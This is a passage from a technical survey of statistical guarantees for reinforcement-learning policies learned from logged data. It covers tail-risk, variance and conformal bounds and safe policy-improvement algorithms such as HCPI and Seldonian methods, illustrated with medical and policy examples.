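With 2,400 episodes, the same band gives lower bounds of 0.68 on A's mean and 0.605 on its 5%-quantile, close to the true values of 0.70 and 0.61. The band's margin of 2.5 percentage points has little effect on an average over all episodes but covers half of the worst 5%. If returns could be as low as −1,000, the bound on the mean would fall to about −24 and the bound on the tail average to about −500, even though A's returns are never below 0.6.

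The band is not always the best method. As the tail level shrinks, the amount it takes off the tail average grows like 1/α, whereas the margin of an older bound by Brown (2007) grows like 1/√α. Brown's method subtracts

(G_max − G_min) × √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn))

from the estimated tail average, where G_max is the best possible return. To certify 0.3 for the worst 5% of A's episodes, Brown's bound needs about 4,400 episodes and the band about 2,400. For the worst 1%, Brown's needs about 22,600 and the band 60,000.

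Brown's bound also requires returns to vary continuously between known limits, which rules out policies B and C. The band requires only a worst possible return. The 2019 paper named the wrong limit as the one its bound doesn't need, and Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. For losses between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) replaces the full range under the square root with the tail average, which improves the bound when losses are small even in the bad episodes. But the margin then depends on the quantity being bounded, so it can't be computed directly.

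Much of the cost in the table comes from using the same margin at every return. Pariente and Indelman also give a general formula for margins that vary with the return, and for a policy like A even a single threshold works much better than the DKW band. After 299 episodes, the lowest observed return, about 0.60, is a valid 95% lower bound on the 1%-quantile. Even if every episode below it returns 0, the average of the worst 5% is at least

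0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48

The DKW band needs 15,000 episodes to reach the same figure. This shortcut works for policy A because A never fails. Policy C returns 0 in 4% of episodes, so the lowest of 299 returns from C would almost certainly be 0.

If the new policy will serve a somewhat different population, Chandak and colleagues show that the band can be widened by the largest possible difference between the two populations' distribution functions of return. This extra width doesn't shrink as the hospital collects more records. If the difference is one percentage point, the bound on the tail average assigns the worst possible return to another fifth of the 5% tail.

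### The variance

The variance of the return, σ², measures how much the return differs between episodes. A company might want to limit it so that customers have similar experiences, and a hospital might want to limit it so that patients respond consistently to a treatment. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) gave the first bounds on a policy's variance that use another policy's data and hold at a guaranteed confidence level.

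The obvious variance estimate, the sample variance of the weighted returns ρG, can be badly wrong, as their counter-example shows. Each episode is one choice between action a, which returns 1, and action b, which returns 0. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time, and the evaluation policy always picks a. The return under the evaluation policy is therefore always 1, and its variance is 0. The weighted return is 2 when the behaviour policy picked a and 0 when it picked b. These weighted returns have the correct mean of 1, but their variance is also 1, and collecting more data does not change that.

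Weighting each squared deviation from the estimated mean, rather than each return, solves the problem in large samples. With two episodes, however, this estimate still averages 1 in the example. The estimated mean comes from the same episodes, so some terms contain an episode's weight ρ as ρ² or ρ³, and only ρ itself corrects the distribution.

The unbiased method starts from the identity

σ² = E_β[ρG²] − (E_β[ρG])²

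The first term is an ordinary weighted average. For the second, the analyst splits the records into two halves, estimates the mean return from each, and multiplies the two estimates, so no episode's weight is multiplied by itself. Individual variance estimates can still be negative. In the example, two records that both show action a give an estimate of −2. This happens a quarter of the time, and the average estimate over all possible data sets is 0.

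Estimates of the variance can also leave out some importance ratios, as per-decision estimates of the mean do. The squared return G² is a sum of products of two rewards, and the product of the rewards at steps i and j needs only the ratios up to the later step. As with the mean, no ratios can be left out when the only reward comes at the end.

To bound the variance from above, the analyst needs an upper bound U on E_β[ρG²] and a lower bound L on the mean. If L is not negative, then

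σ² ≤ U − L²

with an error rate of at most the sum of the two separate ones. Truncating large weighted values gives only lower bounds, so Chandak and colleagues first subtract the largest possible value of G² from every G² and then apply the weights. The results are never positive, and their long tail points downwards. Truncating that tail can only raise the average, which keeps an upper bound valid. Because the weights average 1, the analyst can then add the subtracted constant back. Applied to the failure score 1(G < q), the same trick turns a weighted count of failures into a weighted count of successes, with all the extra noise that involves.

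Subtracting one bound from another can give a very loose result. With 2,400 episodes from policy A itself, and Hoeffding's inequality applied to each term at an error rate of 2.5%, U is typically about 0.521 and L about 0.672, so the bound on the variance is 0.521 − 0.672² ≈ 0.069. A's actual variance is 0.0033, about 20 times smaller. The bound also exceeds policy B's true variance of 0.060, so it cannot establish that A is more consistent than B. Bounding the terms separately ignores that a higher mean usually comes with a higher mean square, which may partly explain why UnO often needed a tenth of the data.

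Chandak, Shankar and Thomas tested their bounds in simulations of insulin dosing, online recommendations and a small gridworld, with 100 trials of each. The bounds with a guaranteed error rate were conservative. Bootstrap intervals were tighter, but their error rate is only approximate.

A more basic defect of the variance as a safety measure is that it treats unusually good and unusually bad results alike. Suppose one policy returns 0.5 in 95% of episodes and 1 in the rest, while another returns 0.5 in 95% and 0 in the rest. Both have a variance of 0.0119. A hospital that allows a variance of at most 0.01 would reject both in favour of a treatment that always returns 0.5, although the first policy never does worse than that treatment and sometimes does much better.

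### What one certificate implies about another

An analyst who has certified one property of the return can deduce something about the others without using more of the allowed error rate, because the deductions hold for every distribution.

| Certified | Mean | α-quantile | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail average ≥ b | ≥ b | ≥ b | – |
| α-quantile ≥ q | ≥ (1 − α)q + αG_min | – | ≥ G_min |
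| Mean ≥ m | – | Pr(G < q) ≤ (G_max − m)/(G_max − q) | ≥ (m − (1 − α)G_max)/α |

A tail-average certificate implies the most, because it also gives lower bounds on the quantile and the mean. Since F⁻¹ never decreases, its average up to height α (the tail average) is no larger than its value at α (the quantile) or its average over all heights (the mean). These implied bounds can be loose. For example, A's tail average of 0.605 shows only that its mean is at least 0.605, while the actual mean is 0.70.

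A quantile certificate gives a lower bound on the returns of the top 1 − α of episodes, but the other returns could be as low as G_min. For policy C, with a 5%-quantile of 0.9 and returns between 0 and 1, the mean is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, close to the true 0.864. If the worst possible return were −1,000, the bound would be about −49. The certificate gives no useful bound on the tail average at the same level α, since every episode in that tail could have the worst return. A quantile certificate at a stricter level does give one, as the calculation with 299 episodes shows.

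For a mean certificate, let p be the probability of a return below q. Those episodes return less than q and the others at most G_max, so

m ≤ μ ≤ pq + (1 − p)G_max

Solving for p gives the limit in the table. Policy B has a mean of 0.828. If the hospital counts any return below 0.5 as a failure and the best return is 1, the limit is

p ≤ (1 − 0.828)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.344

Even if the mean is known exactly, it therefore rules out only failure rates above 34%. B's actual failure rate is 8%, but a policy that returned just under 0.5 in 34% of episodes and 1 in the rest would have almost the same mean. To show a failure rate of at most 5% from the mean alone, the hospital would have to certify a mean of at least 0.975. Its bound on the tail average is above 0 only when the certified mean exceeds 0.95.

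Knowing the variance as well narrows the possibilities. For a given mean and variance, the tail average is lowest when a share α of episodes have one low return and all the others have one high return. This gives

CVaR ≥ μ − σ√((1 − α)/α)

and the quantile has the same lower bound. At α = 5%, the multiplier of σ is 4.36. With exact knowledge of both numbers, the tail average is at least 0.45 for policy A and at least 0.095 for policy C, compared with true values of 0.605 and 0.18. For policy B the formula gives a negative number, which is no help when returns cannot be negative anyway. Estimated values are much less useful than exact ones. The bounds on A's mean and variance from 2,400 episodes, 0.672 and 0.069, put its tail average at no less than −0.47.

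A hospital that cares about bad outcomes should therefore bound the tail directly rather than try to infer it from the mean and variance.

### A range for the next return

A patient about to start treatment may care less about any property of the whole distribution than about a range that will probably contain their own return. Conformal prediction methods compute such ranges by comparing the next outcome with past ones, and they do not need a correct model of either.

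In the simplest case, the past episodes come from π itself. If the past returns and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, the next return is equally likely to have any rank among them. With 19 past returns, the next one has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being lower than all the others, so the lowest of the 19 is a 95% lower limit for it. Using the lowest return as a 95% lower bound on the 5%-quantile instead requires 59 episodes.

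The guarantees differ in what they average over. The conformal limit b satisfies

Pr over data sets and the next episode { G ≥ b } ≥ 1 − α

There is only one probability here and no separate δ. An unlucky data set that gives too high a limit can be offset by another that gives a lower limit than necessary.

If 1,000 hospitals each compute a lower limit from 19 episodes, and returns vary continuously, about 5% of all their future patients will have returns below their own hospital's limit. But that share will be above 5% at about 380 of the hospitals (0.95¹⁹ = 0.377) and above 10% at about 135. With 59 episodes each, it would be above 5% at fewer than 50 hospitals.

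The smaller number can be enough for one patient, whose risk includes chance in both the records and the treatment's outcome. A hospital that will use one set of records to treat thousands of patients has more reason to want the quantile certificate, because a limit that is too high will be too high for all of them.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) extended the idea to records collected under another policy. The method selects records so that, among patients in the same condition, the selected returns have the same distribution as returns under π.

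If we draw an action from π for each record and keep the record only when that action matches the one taken, the selected records have the wrong mixture of actions. Suppose β treats 80% of patients and π would treat 50%. A match on treatment has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and a match on waiting has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so 80% of the selected patients were treated, rather than the 50% π would treat.

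Zhang and colleagues instead draw the action with probabilities proportional to π/β, which here are 0.2 for treating and 0.8 for waiting. A match on treating and a match on waiting then each have probability 0.16, so half of the selected patients were treated, as under π.

The rest of the method has three steps:

- On one part of the selected records, fit a model that predicts a low and a high quantile of the return from a patient's initial condition.
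- On the other part, called the calibration set, measure how far each return lies outside its predicted range, or how far inside it.
- Adjust the range for the new patient by a high quantile of these distances, weighted to correct for the fact that some kinds of patients are more likely to be selected than others.

The method also gives the new patient a weight and assigns it to an infinite distance, because the patient's return is unknown. If that weight exceeds a share α of the total weight, the range is infinite. With equal weights and α = 5%, this happens when the calibration set has fewer than 19 records, the same minimum as before.

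If the analyst knows β's action probabilities, the range contains the next return with probability at least 1 − α for any number of records. If the analyst has to estimate those probabilities, the guarantee holds only in large samples. A poor model of the returns makes the range less informative but does not invalidate it. Taufiq and colleagues' competing method must estimate how likely each return is under the two policies, and in Zhang and colleagues' simulations it was sensitive to errors in that estimate.

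The guarantee is also an average over patients, even though the range depends on the individual patient's condition. If a policy fails only in the 4% of patients with a particular kidney disease, a 95% range could miss the outcome of every one of them and still be valid. Because the range is two-sided, all of the misses could be on the low side, so a hospital that cares only about bad outcomes should compute a one-sided limit.

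Long episodes are again a problem because the drawn action has to match the recorded one at every step. For the earlier two-action policies (0.5 and 0.5 under β, 0.75 and 0.25 under π), half of the remaining records match at each step, so only 1 in 1,024 matches at all ten steps of a ten-step episode. Getting 19 calibration records then takes about 19,500 episodes on average, plus those for fitting the model. To waste less data, Zhang and colleagues suggest either weighting all the calibration records instead of selecting some, or repeating the random selection many times and combining the ranges.

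### How often the ranges were right

Zhang and colleagues tested their ranges on artificial data with one or two decisions, 2,000 episodes and a target coverage of 90%. Each setting had a version with up to 99 irrelevant patient characteristics. All four variants of their method reached the target in most cases. Selecting records by drawing actions from π gave coverage well below 90%, as did the ranges that the researchers adapted from importance-weighted and doubly robust estimates of the mean. With three to five decisions, the new method generally still reached 90%, but it became inefficient as episodes grew longer.

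They also used data from an experiment on a short-video platform with two million daily users. The policy decided which users saw a pop-up recommending the search function, and the return was how often a user then searched. A few users searched far more than the rest, so the mean did not represent a typical user well.

| Variant | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| Single selection | 91.0% |
| Repeated selection | 90.5% |
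| Weighting all records | 89.6% |
| Weighting and repetition | 90.4% |

These figures are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable because the company knew the probabilities with which it had shown the pop-up and each episode had only one decision. The figures are also averages over ten splits of one large data set, so they do not show how much coverage would vary between hospitals with a few dozen usable records each.

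For processes with no fixed end, an analyst never observes a complete return. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, fill in the missing part with a learned model. From a recorded state, they add up the next k discounted rewards and then draw the rest at random from the model's predicted distribution of returns:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k × (return drawn from the model at the state reached after k steps)

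They calibrate the range on these pseudo-returns. Because successive states in one record depend on each other, they sample starting points at random from the whole calibration set. They also favour states and actions that are more common under π than in the records, so they don't have to multiply ratios over an entire episode.

The guarantee is weaker, however, because coverage approaches the target only in large samples, and how closely it does so depends on the errors in the model and the weights. Gan and colleagues found that calibration improved coverage substantially over the model's own quantiles on artificial data and a version of the mountain-car problem.

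With a larger k, the pseudo-returns rely more on observed rewards but require longer records. With γ = 0.99, k = 10 and equal rewards at every step, the observed part makes up less than 10% of the return and the model supplies the rest. If the model omits a rare disaster that happens later, most of the pseudo-returns will omit it too, and calibrating on them will not reveal the error.

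## Turning a bound into a policy improvement algorithm

The certificates described so far apply to a policy that the analyst chose before looking at the records. A hospital that wants a better treatment rule usually has to use the records to find one, and the policy that looks best in that search may look best only by chance.

Suppose an algorithm tests 100 policies, all slightly worse than the baseline, with a 5% error rate per test. If the tests were independent, at least one policy would pass with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Tests on the same records are usually correlated, which lowers this probability, but it can still be far above 5%. This is called the multiple-comparisons problem.

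### One search, one test

High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), the 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, avoids the problem by testing only one policy, on records that played no part in choosing it. It has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the search set to find one candidate policy.
3. Compute the lower bound b on the candidate's mean return from the test set.
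4. Return the candidate if b is at least the baseline μ₀. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

The candidate is fixed before step 3, so a candidate worse than the baseline passes with probability at most δ, no matter how the search found it. A poor search only makes "no solution" more likely. But if the candidate fails, the analyst can't test a second one on the same test set at the same error rate.

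With 900 episodes, the search set has 180 and the test set 720. The exact bound uses 36 of the test episodes to choose its cutoff, which leaves 684 for computing b.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm could supply the candidate. However, one that simply maximises the estimated mean may choose a policy so different from β that its weights vary too much for it to pass. Thomas and colleagues instead look for the policy with the highest score, where

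score(π) = μ̂(π) if b̂(π) ≥ μ₀, and b̂(π) otherwise

Here μ̂ is the normalised weighted estimate of the mean, and b̂ is a prediction of the bound that the test set will give. For the t-test, b̂ takes the average and standard deviation from the search set but uses the size of the test set to calculate the margin. If any policies look likely to pass, the search picks the one with the highest estimated mean; otherwise, it picks the one that comes closest to passing. The bias in μ̂ does not affect the guarantee, because μ̂ is used only in choosing the candidate.

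When the search set is small, this search tends to overfit: it finds a policy that looks excellent on those few episodes and then fails the test. A second version of the algorithm therefore considers only mixtures of a new policy π and the current policy π₀:

λπ(a|s) + (1 − λ)π₀(a|s)

If the current policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and λ is 0.5, the mixture must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. This also limits the importance weights when π₀ generated the records. The ratio for that action is at most 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, compared with 2.5 without mixing. Over ten such steps, mixing reduces the largest possible weight from 9,537 to 269. The algorithm chooses λ by cross-validation, repeatedly optimising a policy on most of the search set and scoring it on the remainder.

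Thomas and colleagues tested the basic version on the mountain-car problem with 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 episodes, running it 100 times at each size. The exact bound never led to a policy change with 50 episodes, but it produced improvements with 900. With cross-validation, it produced improvements with only 400. The t-test needed less data than the exact bound, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 episodes, all three methods led to an optimal policy.

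### Repeating the search as records arrive

A company that collects data continuously will want to run the algorithm more than once. Daedalus, the repeated version, keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the current one. In each round it does the following:

- It collects a batch of episodes with the approved policy that has the highest estimated mean.
- It adds a fifth of the batch to the search set and the rest to the test set, then runs HCPI.
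- If the candidate passes and has a higher estimated mean than every approved policy, it adds the candidate to the list and empties the test set.

The error rate δ applies to each round separately. By the union bound, the chance of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most kδ. (Thomas and colleagues print this limit as 2δ, apparently a misprint.) With δ = 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer provides any guarantee.

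To keep the total error rate below 5% however long the process runs, an analyst could allow 2.5% in the first round and halve the rate each round after that. The tenth round would then have an error rate of about 0.005%. Under a normal approximation, its margin would be 3.9 standard errors instead of 1.645, so it would need 5.6 times as many episodes to keep the margin the same size.

The experiments used a fixed baseline, an estimate of the initial policy's mean. Approved policies are therefore unlikely to fall below that estimate, but the fifth approved policy could still be worse than the fourth. A user who wants to guard against this can raise the baseline after each approval, which makes later tests harder to pass.

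Emptying the test set after each approval wastes data, so the experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps it. Earlier test episodes then help to test the next candidate even though they influenced its selection, by affecting which policy collected the latest batch. The theoretical guarantee covers Daedalus, but it covers Daedalus2 with the exact bound only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues argue that the earlier episodes' influence on the candidate is small and that the benefit of a larger test set outweighs it.

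In the mountain-car problem, Daedalus2 added 50 episodes per round. With the bootstrap, it could guarantee an improvement from as few as 50 episodes. After 200 episodes, its average return with either approximate bound was between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single run of HCPI on 200 episodes. As the policy improves, it collects more episodes like those that even better policies would produce, so the importance weights vary less in later rounds.

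Daedalus2 approved a bad policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on the mountain-car problem, where 5% was allowed, and never did so in a gridworld or a digital marketing simulation. These low rates are only weak evidence that the bounds are accurate, because an error requires a candidate that is worse than the baseline, and a good search rarely produces one. The marketing result also comes from only ten runs.

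Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, used a similar loop with policies from standard offline learning algorithms, which don't account for the test that follows. Each of up to ten rounds added 300 new mountain-car episodes, 20 for learning and 280 for testing. The bootstrap bound never showed that a learned policy had become better than the one generating the data when it used normalised importance weights, but it did with a learned model or a doubly robust estimate, by the fourth round for one of the learning algorithms. The learned policies had moved away from β without any check on their importance weights, and HCPI's score would have discouraged such moves.

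Radi and colleagues tested each policy on new episodes to avoid the multiple-comparisons problem. New episodes prevent the search from influencing the test, but they don't stop errors from accumulating over rounds. If all ten policies were just below the baseline and each was tested independently at the 5% level, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed.

### Testing a quantile instead

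The four steps of HCPI also work with a quantile certificate. Suppose a hospital requires that at most 5% of patients have returns below a threshold q₀. In step 3, it computes an upper bound on the share of returns below q₀ under the candidate policy, and in step 4 it checks that this bound is at most 5%. Bourigault and Bourigault's router experiment was a one-decision example that used a list of candidates fixed in advance instead of a search.

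The search needs a score other than the estimated quantile. That quantile is always one of the recorded returns, so a small change to the policy usually leaves it exactly the same, and the search gets no information about whether the change helped. The estimated share of returns below q₀ changes smoothly as the weights change. A hospital can therefore search for the lowest predicted upper bound on this share until some policies look likely to pass, then choose the one with the highest mean among them. Ranking those policies by their means also gives some preference to policies that remove failures the 5% limit would allow.

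Overfitting is a bigger problem with a quantile than with the mean because the estimate depends on few episodes. In the earlier ten-step example, where π fails in 2% of episodes, the failure-side test needed 1,770 episodes for a 90% chance of a certificate. If these are four-fifths of the records, the search set has about 440 episodes, of which about nine are failures. A flexible search may find a policy that almost never takes the sequences of actions in those nine episodes, so its estimated failure share is close to 0 even if it often fails in other ways. A hospital might therefore need to put more than a fifth of its records in the search set.

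Such a search also makes approximate upper bounds more dangerous. It tends to select policies whose failures are missing from the search set, and if β rarely produces those failures, they are likely to be missing from the test set too. This was the problem with the drug that becomes toxic after ten consecutive doses. A normal approximation might have roughly the right error rate for a typical policy but a much higher one for the selected policy. The exact bound needs far more episodes, but its guarantee holds for any candidate.

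### Two tests and an estimated baseline

A hospital that requires both a better mean and an acceptable quantile can run each test at the full δ = 5%, instead of dividing δ between them, as long as the algorithm returns a candidate only when it passes both. If the candidate's mean is too low, it passes the mean test with probability at most 5%, so the algorithm returns it with probability at most 5%. The same argument applies if the quantile is too low.

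Requiring a candidate to pass both tests makes it more likely that a good policy is rejected. If a good policy passes each test with probability 90%, it might pass both only 80% of the time. The hospital does need to divide δ between the tests if it would accept a candidate that passed either one, or if it wants to report that both bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

Comparing the new policy with the old one is harder for quantiles than for means. If β is the old policy, the difference between the two means is itself an average:

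μ(π) − μ(β) = E_β[(ρ − 1)G]

A single lower bound on this average can show an improvement. To compare quantiles, the hospital needs a lower bound on the new policy's quantile and an upper bound on the old policy's, because the difference between two quantiles is not an average of anything recorded in one episode. If each bound has an error rate of 2.5% and the lower bound is at least as high as the upper one, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the new policy's quantile is at least as high as the old policy's.

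The upper bound requires no weights, because β generated the records. With 1,000 episodes, the 5%-quantile should be near the 50th lowest return. The chance that 65 or more returns fall below the true quantile is about 2%, so the 65th lowest return is a valid upper bound at 97.5% confidence. For policy A, whose returns are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, this bound is about 0.613, close to the true quantile of 0.61.

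The upper bound can be much too high when returns take only a few values. Suppose the old policy returns 0 in 6% of episodes and 0.9 in the rest. Its 5%-quantile is 0, but in nearly three-quarters of data sets, fewer than 65 of the 1,000 episodes return 0, so the upper bound is 0.9. The new policy is then accepted only if its 5%-quantile is shown to be at least 0.9, even though a quantile of 0 would match the old policy.

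It is often simpler to fix the threshold and compare how often the two policies fall below it:

Pr_π(G < q₀) − Pr_β(G < q₀) = E_β[(ρ − 1) × 1(G < q₀)]

This is also an average, so one upper bound at or below 0 is enough to certify the improvement, and δ doesn't have to be split. Episodes in which both policies gave every chosen action the same probability add no noise, because ρ − 1 is 0. If the hospital has no clinical threshold, it can set q₀ to the 5%-quantile of the search set, because the test set plays no part in that choice. The certificate compares the policies only at q₀.

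### Who gains when a quantile rises

A higher quantile does not mean that every patient is better off. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient, whose returns depend only on the policy:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Second kind | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Under the old policy, half of all returns are 0.4 and half are 0.6. Under the new one, half are 0.5 and half are 0.7. The mean and every quantile have risen by 0.1, so given enough data, the new policy would pass any test based on the distribution of returns. Yet half of the patients are worse off, because their returns fell from 0.6 to 0.5.

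If doctors can tell the two kinds of patient apart, they can test each group separately, or give the new treatment only to the first kind. If they can't, the records look exactly as they would if every patient had gained 0.1. No patient goes through the same episode under both policies, so even unlimited records could not distinguish the two cases.

### Limiting a separate measure of harm

The score 1(G < q₀) is one way to measure a bad outcome, but a hospital may also record harms directly. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) proposed that users should be able to define their own measure of undesirable behaviour and limit it separately from the goal. The paper calls algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if they satisfy such limits with a chosen probability.

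For policy improvement, let h be the harm in one episode. The requirement is

Pr over data sets { the returned policy has a higher mean of h than the old policy } ≤ δ

The user only has to recognise harm when it occurs, for instance by setting h to 1 if a patient had a dangerous reaction and to 0 otherwise, and doesn't have to decide in advance how much reward to subtract for a reaction. If h is 1(G < q₀), the requirement becomes the comparison of failure shares above. The user can also set several limits, each with its own error rate.

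The experiment used a detailed simulator of a person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, one episode was one day, and h measured how prevalent hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) was that day. A standard algorithm maximised an expected return that included a penalty for hypoglycaemia. It always changed the treatment and often chose a policy that made hypoglycaemia more prevalent. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such a policy in 200 trials, and found improvements with three to six months of data.

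With no errors in 200 trials, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. As with Daedalus2, the lack of errors may be partly because the search rarely proposed a harmful policy. The comparison with the standard algorithm is more informative because both algorithms penalised low blood sugar in some way. A penalty in the reward lets an algorithm accept more hypoglycaemia in exchange for better control of high blood sugar, while the Seldonian limit does not.

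However, the limit constrains only the mean of h. If h counts the minutes a patient spends below a certain blood sugar level, a policy could lower that mean by replacing many mild episodes with a few severe ones. A hospital that worries about severe episodes should give them more weight in h or set a separate limit for them.

### Testing every candidate

Splitting the records is unnecessary if the candidates are known in advance. The analyst can instead test all of them on the same records and divide δ among them, as with several thresholds. Under a normal approximation with δ = 5%, keeping the same margin takes this many times the episodes needed for one test:

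| Candidates | Error rate per test | Episodes, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 4.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.0017% | 6.4 |

HCPI's search set adds less than this to the data required, because testing on four-fifths of the records raises the total by a factor of only 1.25. But HCPI can pick the wrong candidate, whereas testing every candidate finds any policy whose advantage is large enough.

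*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) divides δ among the candidates in this way. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar partners, such as warehouse robots from another manufacturer. The method uses part of the records to build a model of how the partners behave, then uses that model in doubly robust estimates for each candidate. It selects the policy with the highest estimated return among those that pass.

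The certificates all concerned averages. In a chain-shaped coordination game and two-player blackjack, the average was how often the agents chose the same action, and in a food-gathering game it was the return. Each game had four candidate policies. In the coordination game, choosing by estimated return alone gave an unacceptable policy in 10–25% of runs. The new method never gave one in the coordination or food-gathering games, and did so only occasionally in blackjack, when it used the t-test with very small data sets. In the two larger games, it needed about 5,000 episodes before it regularly returned a policy. The guarantee also assumes that the partners will keep behaving as they did in the records.

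Dividing δ equally is wasteful when candidates resemble each other, because their estimates tend to be wrong together. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, account for this by simulating the estimation errors of all the policies together. They find the multiple k of the standard error for which

μ(π) ≥ μ̂(π) − k × (standard error of μ̂(π))

holds for every policy at once with the chosen confidence. They then choose the policy with the highest lower bound and report that bound. Since all the bounds hold together, the chosen policy's bound remains valid. This works even for infinitely many policies, such as every way of dividing a budget among a few programmes.

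Their main example divides a budget among American social programmes, using randomised-trial estimates of the benefit per dollar of net public spending. Programmes for adults over 25 and for younger people have separate budgets.

| Budget | Estimated benefit per dollar | Standard error | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: highest estimate | 1.39 | 1.11 | −2.14 |
| Adults: highest lower bound | 1.17 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
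| Younger people: highest estimate | 1.84 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Younger people: highest lower bound | 1.64 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

For adults, the programme with the highest estimate offers a package of support services, but its effect is very uncertain. The method puts 97% of the money into Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and most of the rest into job training. For younger people, it divides the money roughly equally between an early education programme and a college grant instead of spending everything on early education.

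The guarantee is approximate because it relies on the estimates being close to normally distributed. Unlike HCPI, the method always returns a policy, although a cautious user could reject any policy whose bound is below a baseline.

The method guards against errors in the estimated means, but not against bad outcomes for individuals. A programme might greatly help most people and ruin one in ten. If the study were large enough, the programme's estimated mean would still have a small standard error, and the method could give it the whole budget.

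### Selecting with added noise

In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) look for a compromise between splitting the records and testing thousands of policies. Their method handles problems with one decision per person, such as whether to send a text message. It takes a fixed list of policies, a goal to maximise and "guardrail" outcomes that must not become much worse. Each requirement compares the new policy's mean outcome with a chosen percentage of the baseline policy's mean.

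The method adds random noise to each policy's lower bounds and keeps the policy if the noisy bounds are high enough, stopping once it has kept a set number. It then recomputes the kept policies' bounds on the same records without noise. Among the policies that pass this second check, it returns the one with the best estimated objective value. If none pass, it returns the baseline policy.

The noise limits how much any single record can influence which policies survive, so the selection depends little on chance patterns in this particular data set. The later bounds then need only a small correction. With the settings in the experiments, the final tests have to use an error rate of about 8.1% to keep the overall rate within the allowed 10%. They also have to correct for comparing several policies, but only the ten or so that survive instead of the whole list.

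Cho and colleagues tested the method on a randomised trial of text messages at a large technology company. They had 2,949 policies and required that user retention not fall and that the cost of messages rise by at most 50%. With 12,000 records and exact bounds, their method found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of simulations and made no errors. Splitting the records as HCPI does and testing every policy each found one in at most 34%.

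Although the method uses the same records for selection and testing, the experiment split the data. The researchers used almost all of the trial's roughly 1.2 million observations to construct the list of policies, which left only about 13,000 for choosing a policy from it.

The advantage also depended on effects being small compared with the noise. In an artificial problem with clearer effects, 2,500 policies and 1,000 records, the method found an acceptable policy in 20% of simulations, compared with 54% for testing every policy and 51% for splitting the records and using a quarter for the search. Using half or three-quarters for the search was worse than using a quarter, which supports HCPI's choice of a small search set, at least when the effects are clear.

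Each of these guardrails is on the mean of an outcome, which can be any quantity between 0 and 1. For example, an operator could score each user 1 if their return is at least q₀ and 0 otherwise, then require that the mean score not fall. This would certify that returns below q₀ are no more frequent under the new policy than under the baseline policy.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, approach the problem from the other direction. They take one new policy π and a safe old policy β, and use the records to decide how far to move from β towards π. For a cap W, the policy they deploy takes each action with a probability proportional to

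min(π(a|s), W × β(a|s))

Suppose β chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and π with 0.9 and 0.1. If W is 0.2, both terms are 0.1, so the result is β. If W is 0.6, the terms are 0.3 and 0.1, which normalize to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If W is 1.8 or more, the result is π.

The user sets a limit on the expected loss, where the loss might be 1 for a harmful action and 0 otherwise. The method starts with a very small cap and raises it in steps. At each step, it reweights the recorded losses and adds an imaginary record with the worst possible loss and a large weight, to allow for the unknown next case. It stops when the weighted average would exceed the limit.

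The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most

limit + max(limit, B − limit) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced. As in conformal prediction, the expectation averages over data sets as well as the next case, with no separate δ. A limit of 5% would therefore allow half of all data sets to lead to policies that cause harm in 8% of cases, if the other half led to policies that cause harm in 2%.

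This weaker guarantee takes fewer records. If we ignore ε and assume that every weight is 1, then 4 harmful actions among 99 recorded ones meet the 5% limit, because adding the imaginary harmful record gives 5 out of 100. Certifying the same limit with 95% confidence while allowing four failures would take 181 records.

Prinster and colleagues found a similar difference when they used a related method to filter false claims out of a language model's medical answers. Both their method and one with a separate δ kept the share of false claims within the limit, but theirs discarded fewer true claims.

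The policy method was tested on two kinds of problem. In the first, an algorithm chose which data to collect next on three data sets, and some choices violated a constraint. The method kept the rate of violations at the limit of 20%, and sometimes the resulting predictions were better than with no limit. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial problem that resembles designing biological molecules. Without a limit, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Limits above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Limits that loose are reasonable when a failure only wastes an experiment, but not when it harms a patient.

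The guarantee also requires exact weights for the records and an old policy that already meets the limit. With several rounds of data, the exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the proof does not cover.

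## Guarantees from learned models and learned return distributions

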